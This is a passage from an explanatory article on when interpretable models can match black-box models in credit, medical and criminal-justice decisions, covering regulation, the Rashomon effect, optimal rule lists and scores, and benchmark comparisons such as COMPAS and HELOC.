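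Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA says the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scores, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the duties on makers. European borrowers can rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

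### Guidance for US banks and medical devices

Bank regulators look at models mainly because a bad one can lose the bank money. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, treats complexity as a source of risk but doesn't forbid it. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives such as interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. A bank could voluntarily compare its black box with the best interpretable model, a comparison that Rudin's reporting rule would require.

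The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing, monitoring and documentation but does not require them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, confirms that examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. Banks can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The same OCC document also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

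The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or AI agents that act on their own. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examining these systems, but it creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on documentation. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the device, show that it performs well and plan for its risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also encourages labels that clearly explain what the AI does and what its limits are. A doctor would therefore learn about the device in general, but not necessarily why it flagged a particular patient. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled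 Device Software Guidance* (2026).

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives developers an incentive to make medical software understandable. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

### One refused loan

The invented applicant from earlier has two missed payments, debts that take 45% of her income and four years in her job. The GAM estimated her risk of default at 27%. Suppose the bank is in the US and refuses anyone above 20%.

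The commentary on Regulation B describes one way to choose the reasons. The bank looks for the factors on which the rejected applicant did worst compared with applicants who only just qualified. In the table, a higher number means more risk, and the averages are invented.

| Factor | Her value on the curve | Average for applicants who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
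| Debt share | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Years in job | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The main reason is her missed payments, and the second is her debts. Her time in the job helped her, so the bank must not list it. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* have suitable wording for both reasons: "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". The bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and it can't simply present the factors that lowered her credit score as its own reasons.

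If the bank had instead used a neural network to refuse her, Regulation B wouldn't prohibit it from taking its reasons from a post hoc explanation. The regulation's commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes, so a post hoc explanation can meet the duty to give reasons if it is faithful to the model.

It can also fail without anyone intending to mislead her. Suppose the network in effect refuses everyone who has either two missed payments or debts above 40% of income, and she has both. Changing either one alone would leave the refusal in place. A method that changed one input at a time and checked only whether the decision changed would therefore wrongly indicate that neither mattered, although they are the two principal reasons. The bank would have to change both together to find them.

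A lender in Vienna would owe her a fuller account of how it used her data, which could include what would have changed the result. If the GAM's curve is at +0.4 for one missed payment, her risk with one missed payment instead of two would have been 18%, and she would have got the loan. A lender using a black-box model can produce the same kind of statement by rerunning her case with one fact changed.

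This works only if the lender can run the model on altered cases. A bank that buys a secret model and can't test it this way can't check the reasons the seller supplies, yet it remains responsible for the notice. The bank should turn the model down, however accurate, unless the seller allows those tests.

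## Signs in advance that a simple model will do

Suppose a bank has found that a black-box model could meet its duties to applicants. It still has to decide whether to look for an interpretable model. The search is worthwhile only if p, the chance that an equally accurate interpretable model exists, is high enough. The bank can roughly estimate p beforehand from how unpredictable the outcome is and how much the results of standard algorithms differ on its records.

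### Crude weights and diminishing returns

Some of the oldest evidence comes from a 1979 psychology paper by Dawes, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. It describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. A formula with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the professors' ratings of students not used to fit it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Putting the three inputs on the same scale and adding them gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments gave 0.19, although Dawes had comparable judgments for only 23 students.

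Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes reports that they need 15 to 20 cases per input to beat equal weights on new cases. Equal weights depend on someone choosing good inputs and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the score. A loan score that added years in the job to missed payments would be useless, because the first lowers the risk and the second raises it.

In a wider pattern that statisticians call the flat maximum effect, weights can be quite far from their best values and still predict almost as well. Suppose two inputs have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If one score counts them equally and another counts the first one double, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank applicants in almost the same order. The effect is about choosing weights for a linear formula, so it doesn't show that a linear formula is good enough.

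Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, made a similar argument about whole methods. Simple models pick up the largest patterns, so complex ones have less left to find. In one version of his example, every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input. The first input explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds 8 percentage points, the third 4 and the fourth 2.5.

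Hand also took ten datasets at random and compared the best published result on each with that of linear discriminant analysis, an early method that separates groups using weighted sums. On the Pima diabetes records, predicting the more common outcome for everyone has an error rate of 35.0%, compared with 22.1% for the linear method and 19.8% for the best method. The linear method therefore achieves 85% of the best method's improvement (12.9 of 15.2 percentage points), the lowest share among the ten datasets.

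When errors are rare, this measure makes the simple method look better than it is. On the Segmentation dataset, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible gain but got 8.3% of cases wrong, compared with 1.4% for the best method. Hand credits this point to Willi Sauerbrei, but answers that such a gap affects few cases and may vanish in real use. Among 10,000 patients, it would mean 690 extra errors, so a hospital should check whether the gap vanishes in its own use.

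Other statisticians accepted much of Hand's argument, but not all of it. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, pointed out that models tie partly because they are compared by error rate. If a bank refuses anyone whose risk is 50% or more, it accepts both an applicant at 5% and one at 30%, so a model that can't tell these two apart makes the same decisions as one that can. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, conceded that modern methods may rank cases more accurately, though he expected his conclusions to hold for other measures. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, offered more evidence for simple rules. He also described a way to compare models when nobody knows how common each outcome will be or how serious each error will be, and called this an important exception to Hand's view that such uncertainty makes small gains irrelevant. Stine, in *Comment*, agreed that simple models can achieve a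 lot but had expected more examples of complex ones failing.

### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman took the opposite view in 2001, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own random forests, which average the forecasts of many trees, predicted better but were too complex for people to interpret.

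Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman based on his own experience. His models with 27 to 36 inputs all did equally well on test data, and one of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts this exchange and thinks Hoadley's experience is the norm. In her view, Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he had in mind were too simple. A linear formula changes the risk score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A GAM can follow that curve. Breiman also judged decision trees by CART, which he helped invent, rather than by the better trees that newer methods can find.

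Breiman and Hoadley may each have been right about the data they worked with, so a bank needs a way to tell which kind of data it has. Breiman supplied the starting point when he noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

### Counting good models

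Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this observation into a quantity. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss of model f on the training data (its error rate, for example), and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ,

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F.

Suppose a bank considers 1,000 possible decision trees, and the best is wrong on 20% of the training loans. With a margin of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%. If there are 120 of these, the Rashomon ratio is 12%.

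If the bank then adds 9,000 larger trees, of which 180 are good enough, and the lowest error stays at 20%, the Rashomon set grows to 300 trees but the ratio falls to 3%. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the class and the margin used to calculate it. Real classes are also far larger than this one, so even a tiny ratio can count as large. For trees seven levels deep, Semenova and her co-authors consider a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷% large.

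### From many good models to a simple one

When a larger share of the models is good, at least one simple model is more likely to be good. Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 trees are simple, and simple trees are good as often as the others. With a ratio of 12%, the chance that at least one of the 20 is good is about 92% (1 − 0.88^20). With a ratio of 1%, the chance is about 18%. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simple models drawn at random from the larger class. They call the setup artificial, since nobody chooses simple models that way. Real simple trees might be good less often than the others.

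Their main theorem drops the lottery and uses distances instead:

1. Treat each model as a point, and let the distance between two points measure how much the models' predictions differ.
2. Assume that the region of good models is wide enough to hold several separate balls, each of radius δ.
3. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ. Then each ball contains a simple model.
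4. Each ball lies inside the region of good models, so these simple models are good too. There are at least as many of them as there are balls.

The theorem also requires a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions can change its loss only slightly. Without this, a simple model could predict almost the same things as a good complex one and still perform badly. Squared error on a bounded scale is smooth in this sense, but the error rate isn't, because a tiny change in a forecast can move it across the cutoff and flip a yes-or-no answer.

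A wide region helps because the simple models can then be cruder. If the balls have a radius of two percentage points of predicted risk, a GAM only has to come within two points of a complex model, whereas with a radius of a tenth of a point it has to match the complex model almost exactly. The bank can't easily find out how large the radius is, and by the article's own account most of the theorem's conditions are hard to check in practice. The theorem is therefore a reason to search for a simple model when there are signs of many good models, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

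### Curves on 52 datasets

Semenova and her colleagues then studied what happens as a class of models grows. They used trees of depth one to seven on 38 classification datasets (predicting a category) and polynomials of degree one to eight on 14 regression datasets (predicting a number). For each class, they plotted the lowest training error against the size of the Rashomon set, which for trees they measured by the ratio.

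All 52 plots had the shape of a Greek capital gamma, Γ, or part of one. As the trees get deeper, the error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or rises. Beyond a certain depth, the error hardly improves and the ratio drops steeply. The bend, called the Rashomon elbow, marks the simplest class that fits about as well as the largest. In the named examples, it came at a depth of one, three or four. On unseen data, choosing the class at the elbow either helped or made no difference.

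A bend of this kind is likely because deeper trees can always fit the training data at least as well as shallower ones, and the number of possible trees grows very quickly with each level. A result of 52 out of 52 is therefore less surprising than it sounds. The curves for trees also stop at depth seven, so they don't show what a forest of several hundred trees would add.

A separate experiment on the 38 classification datasets did include forests. In every dataset where the Rashomon ratio was large, the accuracies of five standard algorithms were within about five percentage points of each other, and their accuracy on new data was within about five points of their training accuracy. The algorithms also had similar accuracy on some datasets where the measured ratio was small, so similar accuracy suggests that many good models exist but doesn't prove it. Five points is also a loose standard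 for similarity, since on 10,000 loans it could mean 500 more wrong decisions.

### Why noisy outcomes favor simple models

Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the inputs can't predict. Two people leaving prison may have the same age and record, but one finds a job and the other doesn't. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

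1. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more from sample to sample. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). In a sample of 200 cases, the standard error of that rate rises from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.
2. Results on the training data become a worse guide to new cases, so flexible models overfit more.
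3. Analysts notice this in cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding out part of the data for testing, and they switch to a simpler class. When the researchers flipped more outcomes in four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is good, so even simpler good models may exist. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the class became more complex. The researchers also prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions, one of which is that some of the inputs are poor predictors.

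The researchers also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good decision trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose as they added noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets still rests mostly on experiments.

Step 3 is the weak point of the argument for a bank choosing between a readable model and a black box, because switching to a simpler class of model is only one way to reduce overfitting. A random forest reduces it by averaging many trees, and the result is still a black box. The argument is also weaker for a lender with millions of records than for a hospital with 500, because an analyst with more data can find much finer patterns despite the noise. With 200,000 cases instead of 200, the standard error in step 1 would be only 0.1 points.

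Rudin divides machine-learning problems into noisy ones, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, and noise-free ones, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the picture determines the answer. She says huge neural networks dominate noise-free work on images and language but "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and she attributes the difference to noise.

The division has exceptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It has little noise, but almost any method does well on it because the digits are so distinct. But very few models are good when a complicated formula generates the outcomes without noise. Anyone who tries to imitate a black box with a simple model faces this situation, because the black box's outputs contain no randomness. The imitation may lose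 accuracy even on a task where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would do as well as the black box.

The noise in a task also depends on the inputs. Patient deaths may look random from admission forms alone but be much easier to predict from hourly blood pressure readings. A hospital that adds such readings should reconsider whether a simple model will do.

### The several-algorithms test

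The bank can put these arguments to use by running several standard algorithms of different kinds. If they perform about equally well and none of them overfits, many good models probably exist, and it is worth searching for an interpretable one. If the complex algorithms do clearly better, Semenova and colleagues advise trying a more complex or more specialized class of models. This test takes much less work than the search itself, because standard software can run all the algorithms.

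Rudin and colleagues report results of this kind for the FICO credit data from the 2018 contest. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a weighted sum of the inputs. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups with a straight or curved boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases.

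| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| SVM, straight boundary | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| SVM, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Apart from the random forest, the methods were within two points of each other in accuracy, which is about as much as each one varied between test samples. But they did not all learn the same model, since boosted trees relied most on an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, while logistic regression relied most on a measure of revolving debt.

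Such a tie is a reason to search for a simple model, and the search was quick here. In 8.1 seconds, the GOSDT method found a tree with seven end points and an accuracy of about 72%. Friedman's warning still applies. The tree can give at most seven different risk estimates, so it may match the neural network's accuracy and still rank borrowers less well. A GAM with 11 inputs took about three seconds and reached an AUC of 0.790, close to the neural network's 0.792.

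How much a tie changes p depends on how often algorithms tie on tasks with and without an equally accurate interpretable rival. Nobody has measured these rates, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a hospital starts with p = 50%, and algorithms tie on 90% of tasks with a rival and 30% of tasks without one. Of 100 tasks, 45 have a rival and a tie, and 15 have a tie but no rival, so a tie raises p to 75% (45/60). Of the 40 tasks without a tie, 5 have a rival, so p falls to 12.5% if the algorithms don't tie.

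In the earlier case, a rival was worth $500,000, and a search cost $150,000 and had a 70% chance of finding a rival if one existed. The expected benefit of searching is about $262,000 after a tie and about $44,000 without one, so the hospital should search only after a tie.

It also matters which algorithms tie. If logistic regression with a few inputs does as well as the neural network, the hospital already has an interpretable alternative. If the forest, the boosted trees and the neural network tie while logistic regression and CART do worse, the result is less clear. Rudin's reply to Breiman applies here, since a GAM or an optimized tree might still match the more complex models.

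### What a tie can hide

Algorithms can be equally accurate because they have found nearly the same model. Semenova and her co-authors suggest comparing the models' predictions case by case. Two models that are each 72% accurate could disagree on as many as 56% of cases, if they were never wrong on the same case. If they disagree on only 1%, their equal accuracy is little evidence of how many other good models exist.

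Simple and complex models can also tie because the inputs are poor. If a bank's records leave out income, every algorithm may reach an AUC of only 0.65. A complex model then gains little from these records, but all the models may be too weak to use. Adding income could improve them all, and could also open a gap between the simple and complex ones. The algorithms can also all learn the same misleading pattern, such as the one about asthma in Caruana's pneumonia data.

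Even when the theorem applies, the simpler model may not be readable, because "simpler" in the theory means that a model belongs to a smaller or less flexible class. A linear formula with 300 weights is simpler than a neural network in that sense, but no loan officer could work through it. The bank therefore has to check whether models small enough for its own users can perform nearly as well as the complex one.

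Simple models can't capture some patterns. Suppose an outcome occurs whenever an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and all combinations are equally common. A generalized additive model (GAM) would do no better than guessing, because no single input helps predict the outcome by itself. A tree would need 1,024 end points, one for each combination. Hand says such artificial patterns are exceedingly rare in real data. Rudin and her colleagues point out that a single tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, but that tree may be far too deep to read. They expect a tree about five levels deep to be enough for many tabular problems, but this is a claim about typical data that doesn't follow from that result.

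It would be easier still if the bank could skip the algorithms and judge from a description of its data, such as the number of records and inputs or how much the groups overlap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested this idea for interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. The researchers trained a model to predict the methods' average performance from features of each dataset. This model explained 64% of the variation between datasets in regression but only 28% in classification. They could also predict how far one method would beat another in regression, except for pairs of very similar methods, but almost never in classification.

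Decisions about loans, bail and diagnosis are mostly classification, where these descriptions were least useful. The comparison also excluded black-box models, so it can help in choosing an interpretable method but can't show whether that method would match a complex one. A bank that predicts default will therefore have to try several interpretable methods on its own records.

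## Building an interpretable rival and comparing fairly

A bank whose standard algorithms are about equally accurate still has to build a model that a loan officer can read. The accuracy gap between that model and a complex one depends partly on how well the bank builds it. Four methods cover the readable forms described earlier, and three of them define the best model in nearly the same way.

### What an extra rule has to earn

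Rudin writes the goal as a single quantity to minimize:

total = share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size is the number of rules in a list or end points in a tree. The penalty λ is the price of each one. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On 10,000 training loans, it would have to correct at least 100 more than it spoils.

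The table applies two penalties to four invented rule lists.

| Rules | Training loans misclassified | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0% | 0.280 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 22.0% | **0.260** | 0.228 |
| 8 | 20.5% | 0.285 | **0.221** |
| 16 | 19.5% | 0.355 | 0.227 |

With the higher penalty, the four-rule list wins. The four extra rules in the eight-rule list correct another 150 loans, but they would have to correct 400 to offset the penalty. With the lower penalty, they need to correct only 80, so the eight-rule list wins.

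Analysts can choose λ by cross-validation or by asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter model. Rudin and colleagues also allow fixed requirements. For example, a bank could insist that the predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise.

### Searching every rule list

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest total. Checking every list one by one is impractical. The paper's data on reoffending produced about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", which can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five.

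The program builds lists one rule at a time and can discard most of them early, because later rules never change the predictions for people whom earlier rules cover. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has a total of 0.30. If two rules together misclassify 29% of all the training cases, any list that starts with them has a total of at least 0.29 + 0.02 = 0.31, so the program drops every such list.

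Two further shortcuts save time. If several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in different orders, the program keeps only the best order. It also looks for people with identical inputs and different outcomes, because any model must be wrong about some of them. Without this second shortcut, the search on the reoffending data took more than 180 times as long.

Once the program has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal. On the reoffending data, it found that list in about a second and took about a minute to finish the proof. The proof covers only the training data, the conditions the analyst supplied and the chosen penalty, so it doesn't show how well the list will predict new cases.

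Lowering the penalty slows the search because the search can eliminate fewer long lists. Angelino and colleagues also predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. With a penalty (λ) of 0.04, the search took less than a second and the best list had two rules. With a penalty of 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and the best list had six to ten rules.

### Whole-number scores

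Point scores are harder to optimize because the points must be small whole numbers. The usual shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose three symptoms each add 0.4 to a patient's log-odds of dying, and a patient with none of them has a 10% risk. A patient with all three has a risk of about 27%. Rounding turns each 0.4 into 0, so the score puts this patient's risk at 10%. Analysts can multiply the weights before rounding them, but Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, warn that scaling and rounding can harm calibration in ways that are hard to fix.

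Their method, RiskSLIM, chooses the points directly. In the version Rudin describes, each input gets a whole number of points from −10 to 10, and λ is the penalty for each input whose points aren't zero. RiskSLIM replaces the error rate with the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the actual outcome. If a borrower repays, a forecast of 60% for default has a loss of 0.9, and a forecast of 90% has a loss of 2.3. The search therefore favors accurate probabilities, not just correct yes-or-no answers.

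Calculating this loss means going through every record, so RiskSLIM avoids doing it for every possible score:

1. It starts with a rough estimate that is never higher than the true loss.
2. It finds whole-number points that do well on the estimate.
3. It calculates the true loss for those points and uses the result to raise the estimate around them.
4. It repeats this until the estimate leaves little or no room for a better score.

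The running time grows only in proportion to the number of records, although a large number of inputs is still a problem.

One score that RiskSLIM produced predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, for a total of two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 loses one point for age, and if no other item applies, their predicted risk is 11.9%.

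A proof that a score is optimal is useful when the score performs badly. If a hospital allows only five inputs and the best possible score still predicts poorly, then either the limit of five is too strict or a point score is the wrong form. If the score was made by hand, the hospital can't tell whether the limit is too strict or the score was built poorly. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before he used RiskSLIM.

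### Trees planned as a whole

CART chooses one question at a time, which fails when two questions help only in combination. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either condition alone doesn't improve the forecast, so CART's selection rule doesn't favor starting with either, even though a tree that asked about both, with four end points, would forecast perfectly.

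GOSDT, the tree method from earlier sections, minimizes the error rate of the whole tree plus a penalty of λ for each end point. It treats each group of records as a separate problem. The best tree for all borrowers consists of a first question and the best trees for the two groups it creates. Different sequences of questions often produce the same group, since asking about age and then debts separates people in the same way as asking about debts and then age. GOSDT solves each group once and reuses the answer. Like CORELS, it drops a question as soon as it can prove that no tree starting with that question will beat the best one so far.

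If an analyst stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far the current tree could be from the best one, according to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020). Numerical inputs make the search especially difficult, since an income column with 5,000 different values allows 4,999 yes-or-no questions of the form "is income above this amount?"

McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, use a black box made of boosted trees to speed up the search for a readable decision tree. They train the boosted trees first and keep only the cutoffs that those trees need. They also limit the depth of the readable tree. And they assume that it won't beat the boosted trees on any group of records, so the search can stop working on a group once it has matched the boosted trees' performance there. Together these guesses make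 the search faster by several orders of magnitude.

A bank that already has a black box can therefore use it to build the rival. But the guesses can remove the best tree from the search, so failing to find a good tree this way is weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one in a full search.

### One curve at a time

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalized additive model whose curves come from many small trees. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review this family of methods in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. Training on loan records would go roughly as follows:

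1. Every applicant starts with the average forecast, say a 20% risk of default.
2. A small tree that uses only missed payments finds that people with two or more default 35% of the time. The program moves their forecast a small part of the way, perhaps to 20.5%.
3. A second tree uses only debts and works on the errors that remain. A third uses only years in the job.
4. The program returns to missed payments and goes around again, often thousands of times.
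5. Adding up all the trees for missed payments gives one curve, and the other inputs get theirs in the same way.

The small steps matter because borrowers with missed payments often have heavy debts too. If the first tree made its whole correction at once, the model would attribute to missed payments much of what the debts explain.

The program can then add a few terms that each combine two inputs, such as debts and age. It looks for the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and each pair the program adds gives the user a two-way chart to read besides the curves.

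An EBM has no proof of optimality, and because it usually keeps every input, it can be much longer than a point score. Rudin and colleagues suggest additive models with at most pairwise interactions for numerical data, and trees or rule lists for categorical data with more complicated interactions. Scoring systems suit people who need to memorize the model. A bank that isn't sure which kind of data it has can try two or three kinds of model.

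### Rules for a fair comparison

Both models need the same records, inputs and split between training and test cases. If experts create a new input for the rival, such as the number of missed payments in the past six months, the black box should get it too.

The models also need equal tuning. Most methods have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the penalty λ or the number of trees, and Rudin notes that these often affect performance more than the choice of algorithm. Equal effort is hard to define when one method has a single important setting and another has a dozen. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tabular data, tries the default settings and 200 random combinations for nearly every method. It chooses among these by cross-validation within the training data, and only then uses the test cases. Choosing the settings that did best on the test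 cases would overstate the accuracy.

The third rule is to compare the models case by case and measure the uncertainty of the difference between them. Suppose a bank tests both on 2,000 loans. Only the black box is right on 110 of them, and only the rival is right on 90. On the other 1,800, the models are both right or both wrong, so those loans don't affect the lead. The black box leads by 20 loans, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of this difference is about √(110 + 90)/2,000, or 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4. If the bank treated the two accuracies as separate measurements of about 75% each, the interval would be almost twice as wide.

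Last, the bank should decide before the test how large a gap it would ignore. If it sets this margin at two points, it can't yet treat the models as equal, because the interval above reaches 2.4. Many analysts would still report no significant difference, since the interval includes zero. A test on 8,000 loans with the same rates of disagreement would give an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The black box would then be measurably better, but the bank could still treat the rival as equal because the whole interval lies below two points.

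Setting the margin after seeing the results lets each side choose one that favors its own model. If the complex model is 1.8 points more accurate, its seller could propose a margin of one point, and an advocate of readable models could propose three. The right margin depends on what a point of accuracy is worth in the decision being made.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS, the secret risk score that uses more than 130 inputs. Their data covered people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014, before trial. Of 7,214 records, 6,907 were complete. Prosecutors charged 46% of these people with a new crime within two years, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

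The researchers split the records into ten parts. They trained CORELS on nine parts with λ = 0.005, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more, on its 1-to-10 scale, as a prediction of reoffending. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%.

In seven of the ten rounds, the best list had three rules like those described earlier, based on age, sex and prior offenses. In the other three rounds, it also had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. A fourth rule has to correct about 31 of the 6,217 training cases to outweigh the penalty for adding it, so a slightly different sample can change whether it is included. With sex removed from the inputs, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten rounds, and its accuracy was still comparable to that of COMPAS.

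Angelino and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between rounds (1.8 points for CORELS and 1.9 for COMPAS) but not how often the two disagreed about the same person. If we assume they disagreed on 30% of people, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from CORELS being 1.8 points better to COMPAS being 0.8 points better, so CORELS would pass with a margin of one point.

The comparison favors CORELS in one respect, because CORELS learned from the same county and years that supplied the test cases, while experts had designed COMPAS earlier for wider use. A test in another county would be fairer. The comparison also used a single cutoff. A judge who distinguishes a score of 6 from a score of 9 gets information that a yes-or-no list can't give, so a point score would be a better rival for judges who use scores this way. Even so, the comparison gave a court in Broward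 County no evidence that COMPAS's extra inputs made yes-or-no predictions more accurate.

Both models wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. With the rule list, readers can at least see a possible reason, because it uses age and past crimes, and the black defendants in these data were on average younger and had more past crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants).

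COMPAS is probably not a complex model, so beating it doesn't show that a complex one would fail. Angelino and colleagues also ran random forests, support vector machines and other standard algorithms, and found no significant differences in accuracy. But they left these algorithms on their default settings and gave them age in the same five bands that CORELS used. A random forest with exact ages and tuned settings might have done better.

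### Home-equity loans

The credit data from FICO's 2018 contest allow a test against stronger models. The dataset is called HELOC, after the home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the borrower's house. Erickson and colleagues include it in TabArena, which uses the same data splits for every method. The table gives the average AUC after tuning. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for boosted trees, and TabPFNv2 is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tabular data.

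| Model | AUC on HELOC |
|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.792 |
| XGBoost | 0.797 |
| CatBoost | 0.798 |
| LightGBM | 0.799 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 0.799 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.801 |

The EBM matches the best boosted trees and trails TabPFNv2 by 0.002, which means TabPFNv2 would correctly rank about two more of every 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower. Most of the scores vary by about 0.005 from split to split. Erickson and colleagues don't give the paired difference for these two models, so the gap may be due to chance. A bank that accepts a gap of up to 0.01 could reasonably treat the two models as equal, subject to a paired test on its own loans.

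The linear model trails TabPFNv2 by 0.015, which is more than that margin. A bank that tried only logistic regression would conclude that readable models perform worse on these data. The EBM is also readable, but it can fit curves and interactions between pairs of features. It recovers 0.013 of the 0.015, so nearly all of the linear model's shortfall comes from lacking those curves and interactions.

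Rudin and colleagues got a different ranking on the same contest data, with logistic regression ahead of boosted trees. The difference could come from the tuning, the data splits or how each team prepared the inputs. Erickson and colleagues reviewed older benchmarks and found that datasets with the same name often had different inputs or even different outcomes, which made many comparisons between studies invalid. A bank therefore has to run both the interpretable model and the black box itself, rather than compare its own model's score with a published score for the black box.

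A bank should also test the model in the form it plans to use, such as a single EBM. By default, TabArena instead tests the combined predictions of eight copies of each model, trained on overlapping parts of the data.

### Comparisons that mislead

A seller can make a black box look good by comparing it with a weak interpretable model. A hypothetical black box that is right on 74% of new cases would beat the CART tree from the earlier example (69%) by five points, but the GOSDT tree (73%) by only one. Newer software doesn't guarantee a strong rival. Rudin mentions one company's tree software whose reported results in 2017 were often no better than CART's.

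Shortening a complex model by hand can also produce a weak rival. For the New York weapon searches, another team had started with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three largest weights and rounded them to 3, 1 and 1. Officers add up the points and search anyone who reaches a threshold. They would search over 30% of the people in the data with a threshold of 1, and find less than 25% of the weapons with a threshold of 2 or more. The lists from CORELS found at least 40% of the weapons with well under 25% of the searches. Both models are readable, so the difference comes from how the researchers built them.

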